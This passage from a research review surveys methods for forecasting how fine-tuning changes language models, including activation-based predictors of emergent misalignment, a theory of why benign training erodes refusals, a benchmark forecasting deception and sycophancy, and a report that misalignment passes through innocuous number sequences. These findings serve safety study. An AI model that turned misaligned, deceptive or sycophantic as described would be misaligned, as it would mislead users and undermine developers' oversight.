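They then fitted a linear model that uses these 150 numbers to predict the harmlessness score of the fine-tuned model's answers. The fitting method, Lasso, sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

To judge the predictions, they used R², the share of the variation between questions that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here y is a question's actual score, ŷ is its predicted score, and ȳ is the average score. R² is 0 when the prediction is always the average and 1 when every prediction is perfect. In cross-validation, which tests the formula on questions not used to fit it, R² was between 0.2 and 0.5. Activations from both the base model and the instruction-tuned model worked.

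This is only a limited forecast. The activations come from before the harmful fine-tuning, but fitting the formula requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer therefore can't use it to predict how a new dataset will affect a model before training on that dataset. Random directions also carry information about a question's topic and form, so the formula may work partly by identifying which kinds of question invite harmful answers. The base model's own scores predicted the scores after fine-tuning less well, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

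Li and colleagues' measure needs no scores from the trained model. They averaged the starting model's activations over all the training prompts, then measured each of 822 test prompts' distance from that average as one minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. It was −0.07 in the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern is not just due to some prompts always drawing worse answers.

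Distance predicts a single answer less well than the correlation suggests, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating it. They also report the result from each model's best layer, although many other layers showed the pattern. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The closest prompts for insecure code did not tend to be open-ended, but the correlation still held.

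Betley and colleagues had seen the same tendency without looking at activations. Their model gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python or JSON code, which resembles the training data. So the effect of fine-tuning is broad but uneven, and the starting model's activations give some indication of where it will be strongest, but not yet of how strong it will be overall.

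### Sensitive directions in the weights

Harmless training can damage safety as well. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why training on something like mathematics problems would weaken a model's refusals. They look at directions in the weights, not the activations. Here θ* stands for the weights of the aligned starting model, and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes. For small changes, the loss of a skill such as refusing dangerous requests is approximately

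Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where the Fisher matrix F records how strongly the model's answers on that skill respond to each change in the weights. The theory assumes that a small number of directions account for most of this sensitivity.

A random change would almost never do harm. With 10 sensitive directions among a billion weights, only about a hundred-millionth of its squared length would lie in them. Springer and colleagues argue that real training differs because the path curves. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives. After a short training time t,

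Δθ ≈ −g t + ½ H g t².

Suppose the first term has no component in the sensitive directions. The second may still have one. If P projects onto those directions and γ is the size of PHg, the model has moved a distance of about ½γt² within them. If λ is the smallest sensitivity among these directions, the damage is at least about

½ λ (½ γ t²)² = ⅛ λ γ² t⁴.

Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16, and doubling the curvature coupling γ quadruples the damage. If the gradient pointed partly into the sensitive directions from the start, damage would grow with t² instead and show up sooner. Avoiding those directions at first therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

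The law assumes that the starting model matches the desired behaviour exactly, or at least meets a weaker version of this condition. Sensitivity must also lie in a few directions, the initial gradient must not point along them, and γ must be greater than zero. The approximation holds only early in training, while the weights are close to where they started. The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is therefore inevitable only where these conditions hold, which has to be checked for each model and task.

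The late onset in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs is not a test of the theory, although it superficially resembles a quartic curve. At step 8 of 40, such a curve has reached only 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, of its final height, but many other curves also start flat, and those models were trained on harmful data. A better test would estimate λ and γ for many tasks before training, then check whether these estimates rank the tasks by the damage each one does. Springer and colleagues take a step towards such a test by relating overlap with sensitive directions to the loss of safety in their own experiments.

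### Forecasts that mainly read the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the most extensive test so far of forecasts made before training, though it hardly uses the model itself. Its benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

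To find out which failures emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, with one misaligned option per question. A failure counts as emerging if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning normally causes in that model. The 426 test cases combine the five most capable models with datasets held back from the forecaster's training, to simulate predicting a strong new model's behaviour from experience with weaker ones.

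The forecaster combines four numbers:

- α, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as judged by a language model that reads samples of it
- B, the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, which measures how generally corrupting the dataset is
- b, how often the target model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

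After rescaling each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

If all four are average, the probability of failure is 12 per cent. Increasing γ and B together by one standard deviation raises it to 48 per cent, while increasing b by the same amount lowers it to 10 per cent. The two data scores are almost perfectly correlated, and the forecasts are just as good without γ, so its negative weight does not mean that targeted data are safer.

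Chen and colleagues report an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.801. This means that, given one randomly chosen case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher score about 80 per cent of the time. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show whether failures forecast at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, but this forecaster was also fairly well calibrated.

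Leading language models did much worse when the researchers asked them for a forecast, scoring AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the results of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

The next table shows what each kind of information contributes. The full forecaster scores slightly below 0.801 here because the researchers fitted it on less data for this comparison.

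| Information used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within one kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of the failure (α) | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| α and the model's prior behaviour (b) | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| α, b and both data scores | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The model's prior behaviour, b, has an AUROC of only 0.410 on its own. It looks more useful in the last column, where adding it raises the score from 0.500 to 0.700. Within one kind of failure, models that start with lower rates tend to show larger increases. Chen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the scoring, which counts only the gain over the starting rate. They describe their forecaster as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

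These results leave open whether a model's internals are informative, because b describes what the model answers and the forecaster uses no activations, partly because several target models, such as GPT-4.1, are proprietary. In the training cases, the kind of failure accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33 per cent and the model for 19 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent came from particular combinations of model and dataset, along with noise in the labels. A measure that depends on both the model and the data, such as Li and colleagues' distance, might explain some of that remainder, but nobody appears to have tested one on this benchmark.

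The benchmark includes only SFT datasets, most with about 1,000 examples, and its multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in long simulated conversations, the improvement over unfiltered data was too small to distinguish from chance.

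Reading the training data also fails to predict misalignment when the content looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that subliminal learning can pass on misalignment through number sequences, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

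## Scores computed before training

The forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* uses mainly the training data and predicts only misbehaviour. Other researchers have looked for scores that could work for any kind of fine-tuning. These scores are computed from the starting model's activations, the probabilities it gives to sample answers, or the first hundred steps of training. They predict different outcomes, such as how much accuracy will change in other subjects, which neurons will change, which of several models will end up best, or what the final test score will be. A score that predicts one of these outcomes well may be no use for predicting another.

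### Using a prompt to rehearse training

Fine-tuning a model on mathematics often changes its accuracy in other subjects. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which subjects will change most. They compute their SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) using a sparse autoencoder and some solved examples, without training the model.

They first measured how fine-tuning changes the features. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and compared its features at layer 25 before and after. Of the autoencoder's 28,672 features, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. Accuracy in mathematics fell quickly when the most-changed features were set to zero, but not when random ones were.

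To find these features without training, the researchers put two of the worked solutions in the prompt. Let h_j(x) be the strength of feature j on question x, and let C be the two solutions. The predicted shift of feature j is

s_j = average over x of [h_j(C, x) − h_j(x)]²,

and the 100 features with the largest s_j form the set D. Of these, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The same comparison on raw activations, without the autoencoder, gave a much smaller overlap.

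The second step measures how much another subject T involves the features in D. The researchers take five solved examples from that subject, C_T, and compute

STS(T) = average over x in T of Σ [h_j(C_T, x) − h_j(x)]², summed over j in D.

Suppose D had only two features. If engineering examples shifted them by 3 and 1, engineering would score 9 + 1 = 10. If law examples shifted them by 1 and 0, law would score 1, so the score would predict a larger change in engineering. A simpler version of the score adds up the strengths h_j(x) on questions from the subject and uses no examples.

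The researchers trained three models on LIMO and measured how much their accuracy changed on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The table gives the correlation between each version of the score and the size of the change.

| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

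The correlation for the version with examples was 0.77 when the Qwen model was trained on code instead, and 0.71 when it was trained on conversations about health. A probe used to predict the changes directly from activations reached only 0.03.

These correlations are probably too high because the researchers used only the subjects whose accuracy changed most and least, which leaves out the middle cases that are hardest to rank. They also had to train the model before they could choose those subjects. The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. That mattered little here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject (for the Qwen model, by 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law), but a developer would usually want to know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

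The score may still help in choosing data. The researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to LIMO, split in proportion to the two subjects' scores. Training on this mix protected performance in both subjects about equally well and raised accuracy on a separate mathematics test by 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 without the extra examples.

### Why examples resemble training, and where they don't

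A simplified attention head illustrates why examples in a prompt can have an effect like training. Suppose a layer turns its input q into Wq, and the head adds the value v_i of each earlier token i, weighted by how well that token's key k_i matches q. Without the softmax that real heads use to normalize these weights, the result is

Wq + Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (W + Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q.

The earlier tokens have the same effect as adding Σ v_i k_iᵀ to the weights. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, −η Σ e_i x_iᵀ, where x_i is the layer's input and e_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. But the two sums may not point in similar directions, so researchers have to test whether they do for each kind of training.

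STS largely failed for RL. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO and used textbook solutions as the examples, STS correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong again when they replaced the predicted features with those that RL had changed. So the second step of the method still worked, but the features predicted from the examples were the wrong ones. In RL, a model learns from its own answers, which may differ greatly from textbook solutions.

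Prompting a model with examples can also fail to match fine-tuning on them when fine-tuning has broad effects. Researchers have found that a model can become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice but behave normally when a few of the same examples are in its prompt. Some have tried to correct this by training the model to predict how it would generalize from fine-tuning. They made 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each on a different subject, such as careers or finance, and kept 50 for testing. For each pair of training subjects, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the first and recorded its answers about the second. They then trained the original model to give those answers with only examples from the first subject in its prompt.

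The researchers graded predicted and actual answers for malice from 0 to 100. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the predictions on unseen subjects were more accurate than those of the untrained model and those of two baselines that used real results but ignored either the training subject or the test subject. With a half-billion-parameter model, the method was less accurate than both baselines.

This is a weak test of foresight, because someone who had seen a few of the results could guess that bad advice in one subject leads to bad advice in others. The researchers wanted to add cases that would surprise people but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Alignment Forecasting*, models asked to predict the results of their own fine-tuning did slightly worse than chance.

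### Silent neurons near their threshold

Some scores predict where training will change the network. Simply picking the neurons that are already most active on the task misses some of the neurons that training changes. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry* (Konrad, 2026), a working paper, explains why this obvious method misses them.

In the MLPs of most current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

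a = σ(g·x) · (u·x).

Here x is the input, g and u are the neuron's weights, and σ(g·x) is the gate, which scales the second term. Qwen models use σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is zero at z = 0 and close to zero when z is very negative.

Two neurons with u·x = 2 have gate inputs of z = −8 and z = 0. Their activations are −0.005 and 0, so both are practically inactive. If training raises z by 0.5 in each, the first neuron's activation changes by only 0.003, while the second's rises to 0.62. The second changes more because it started at the threshold, where the gate's output is zero but its slope is not.

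The derivative of the activation with respect to the input contains both quantities:

∂a/∂x = σ′(g·x)(u·x) g + σ(g·x) u.

Konrad's Input Sensitivity Score combines the gate's output σ with its slope σ′, so it can rank the second neuron far above the first. A ranking based only on activation size cannot do this, because any increasing function of that size puts all silent neurons at the bottom.

Konrad tested the score by multiplying it by the size of the gradient and using the product to rank the neurons in one layer of each of two instruction-tuned models. The table shows how many of the top 50 neurons were among those that short fine-tuning runs then changed.

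| Ranking | Gemma-2-2B-it | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score and gradient | 41 | 25 |
| Best ranking that increases with activation | 36 | 18 |
| Activation size alone | 28 | 14 |

A random choice would find about two in Gemma, where fine-tuning changed 398 of the layer's 9,216 neurons. But those 398 are pooled across all the fine-tuning tasks, so a neuron counts as a hit even if a different task changed it. The score also finds only five more neurons than the best activation-based ranking in Gemma, and seven more in Qwen. It could help an auditor decide which neurons to watch, but it doesn't predict whether the new behaviour will be easy to teach or will last.

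Chen and colleagues extrapolate from a tiny trial run to predict which components will matter after fine-tuning, and they compared their predictions with the fully fine-tuned model. In Mistral-7B, about 30 of the top 50 predicted components were also in the fine-tuned model's top 50 on each of three tasks. A trial run on 1 per cent of the data gave better predictions than one on 10 per cent, perhaps because the smaller run gives a cleaner starting direction for the extrapolation. Predictions from only one or two examples varied widely.

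The researchers used fully trained models to find suitable ranges for the multiplier K, which sets how far to extrapolate, so the test isn't a pure forecast. The best values were between 10 and 80 for tasks that the model almost always failed before training, and below 10 for tasks it could already do fairly well, so a developer could use the model's initial accuracy as a rough guide to the range.

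A single gradient can also predict which answers will change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the gradient at the starting weights to estimate how far fine-tuning would move a score on each group of test prompts. The estimates correlated with the real changes as strongly after 20 steps as later in training. But the estimates for one dataset predicted the changes from another dataset nearly as well, so they mostly identified prompts on which the score moves easily and gave little information about the effect of a particular dataset.

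### Choosing which model to train

A developer choosing among several models mainly needs to know which will do best after training. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) was an early attempt to predict this from the accuracy of small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The classifiers tested for seven linguistic properties, such as tense or whether the subject is singular or plural, at each of 12 layers, giving 84 accuracies per model. Accuracy is a simpler measure than the description lengths that Lovering and colleagues used.

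A linear formula using three of these 84 accuracies predicted a model's fine-tuned accuracy on a language task with an error 42 to 81 per cent smaller than a formula using random numbers. But the researchers chose the best three for each of six tasks by trying all 95,284 combinations. With only 25 models, some combinations would fit well by chance.

The 25 models were also closely related. Five were ordinary pretrained models such as RoBERTa, and the other 20 were copies of four of these that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text. Damage lowers both the probe accuracies and the fine-tuned accuracy, so part of the result may only show that probes can detect damage.

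*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) studies a problem closer to a developer's real choice, predicting which of two versions of a model will do better after SFT. It compares 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, pretrained in different ways. Choosing by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was right less often than chance. Accuracy with a few examples in the prompt was more useful, and a classifier that combined several such measurements chose correctly in about 75 per cent of pairs. The tests included models the classifier had not seen and transfer from one task to another.

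Like the results from the 278 city models, this suggests that pretraining loss is a poor predictor when models are the same size. None of the measurements uses activations, so a probe or circuit score would have to beat 75 per cent to justify the extra effort in this setting.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, avoid asking base models to write answers, which they often do badly. Their method, RuDE, tests whether a model can recognize a better answer:

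S = share of pairs for which p(y⁺ | x) > p(y⁻ | x).

Here y⁺ is an answer to prompt x that meets every item on a checklist, and y⁻ is an answer of similar length written to violate one to five items. The 28,683 pairs cover medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. A model that already prefers the better answers should need less post-training to produce them.

The researchers scored base models from several families, with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, then looked up how well the developers' post-trained versions did on open-ended tests. The scores had a correlation of 0.91 with results on following complicated instructions. Multiple-choice knowledge tests, the usual way to compare base models, correlated only weakly with results on the medical test.

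However, each developer used its own post-training. A company that builds strong base models probably also has good post-training data, which would raise the correlation even if the base model mattered less. The RL experiment is a better test of the base model's contribution. Qwen3-4B-Base had a higher RuDE score than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and it also performed better after RL. But this is a single comparison, and the two models' pretraining differs in many ways.

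### What a hundred steps add

*TuneAhead* predicts the final accuracy of a particular fine-tuning run from 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how poorly a reference model predicts the text. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps and include how steadily the loss falls and how large the gradients are. A set of small decision trees, fitted to earlier runs, makes the prediction.

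The main test used 370 held-out runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The outcome was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the early loss curve | 7.43 | 33% |
| Perplexity of the training data | 6.58 | 33% |
| Dataset descriptions only | 3.50 | 49% |
| Trial run only | 3.38 | 56% |
| ProxyLM, based on smaller models' results | 2.11 | 86% |
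| Both kinds of information | 1.47 | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of information more than halves the error of using either alone. Doubling the trial run to 200 steps hardly improved the forecasts. If a developer had trained only the runs forecast to reach at least 55 per cent accuracy, they would have saved 58 per cent of the computation and kept 94.5 per cent of the runs that did reach that level.

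Many of the runs seem to have been easy to tell apart. The reported errors imply that final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so some runs must have badly damaged the model. One scored 20.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After the researchers lowered its learning rate and removed duplicates and outliers from the data, it reached 48.7 per cent. Recognizing a run that will damage the model is useful, but easier than predicting which of two sound datasets will teach a behaviour better.

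How much a trial run helps depends on the task. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* describes the squared error of the best possible forecast after c steps as roughly

error(c) = E + A·c^(−α),

where E is the part that no amount of observation removes, A is the size of the part that it can reduce, and α is how quickly that part shrinks. If α is 1, a trial run ten times as long cuts the second part to a tenth. If α is 0.3, it only halves it. In the paper's experiments, uncertainty about sentiment classification disappeared almost at once, so descriptions of the model and data were nearly enough. For school mathematics it fell slowly, and short trial runs gave unstable forecasts.

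More information can make a forecast worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted the final loss of training runs from the first part of the loss curve, with or without details of the run. On fine-tuning runs, the details slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts but made Claude Opus 5's clearly worse. In one run with ten passes through the data, the loss was 0.625 when the visible curve ended and 0.526 at the end of training. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the details. Its explanations for such runs usually mentioned memorization, and it greatly overestimated how much memorization would lower the loss.

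### Do internals improve on a trial run?

The methods differ too much for a single ranking, but the table sets out what each one uses and how hard its test was.

| Method | What it reads | What it predicts | Result | What the test held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | Features with and without examples in the prompt | Size of accuracy changes by subject | Correlation 0.77–0.81; direct probe 0.03 | No fitted rule, but subjects chosen after training |
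| Gate geometry | Gate output, gate slope and gradient | Neurons that training will change | 41 of 50; activation size 28 | No separate models or tasks reported |
| Neuron-shift forecasting | Component effects before and after a tiny trial run | Important components after training | About 30 of the top 50 | Multiplier range chosen using trained models |
| Three probes (2022) | Accuracy of classifiers on activations | Fine-tuned accuracy | Error 42–81% below random features | Some of 25 closely related models |
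| Checkpoint selection (2025) | Perplexity and few-example accuracy | Better of two models | About 75%; chance 50% | Whole models; also transfer between tasks |
| RuDE | Preference between good and flawed answers | Scores of post-trained models | Correlation 0.91 on instructions | No fitted rule; several model families |
| *TuneAhead* | Dataset descriptions and 100 training steps | Final accuracy | Error 1.47 points; ProxyLM 2.11 | Runs on the same model |
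| Self-prediction | Training examples in the prompt | The model's own later answers | Beat baselines at 4 billion parameters | Subjects, all of them harmful advice |

Few of these tests held out a whole model. *TuneAhead* also worked on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, with errors of 5.02 and 3.75 points, but only after the researchers fitted a new predictor to hundreds of runs on each. The checkpoint selection tests did hold out models, but all the models were the same size. Borkar and colleagues' memorization forecasts transferred between model families and remain one of the stronger results for measurements taken from the model itself.

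None of the studies shows that reading activations or circuits predicts results better than an ordinary trial run does. The tests of STS and gate geometry include no trial-run baseline, and *TuneAhead* doesn't use activations. Qu's measurements of skills and complete solutions, which are based only on answers, have not been compared with a trial run either.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared rankings of components taken before and after their trial run. In one version of the experiment, they gave larger adapters to higher-ranked components. Arithmetic accuracy was 76.4 per cent with a random ranking, 83.5 per cent with a ranking from the starting model, 99.6 per cent with a ranking taken straight after the trial run, and 100 per cent with an extrapolated ranking. The trial run accounted for most of the improvement. On harder problems, with up to seven digits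 or six steps, the extrapolated ranking worked much better than the post-trial ranking, so using internals more carefully did help there. However, the experiment measures how well a ranking guides training rather than how accurately it predicts the result.

A trial run is also usually less work. *TuneAhead*'s 100 steps took under eight minutes on average, whereas STS requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which someone may have to train first. Examining internals is more likely to be worth the effort when early training looks uninformative, as in the runs where misalignment appeared only after the model had learned most of the coding task. A direct test would add STS or a similar score to *TuneAhead*'s 24 measurements and check whether the error on held-out models falls.
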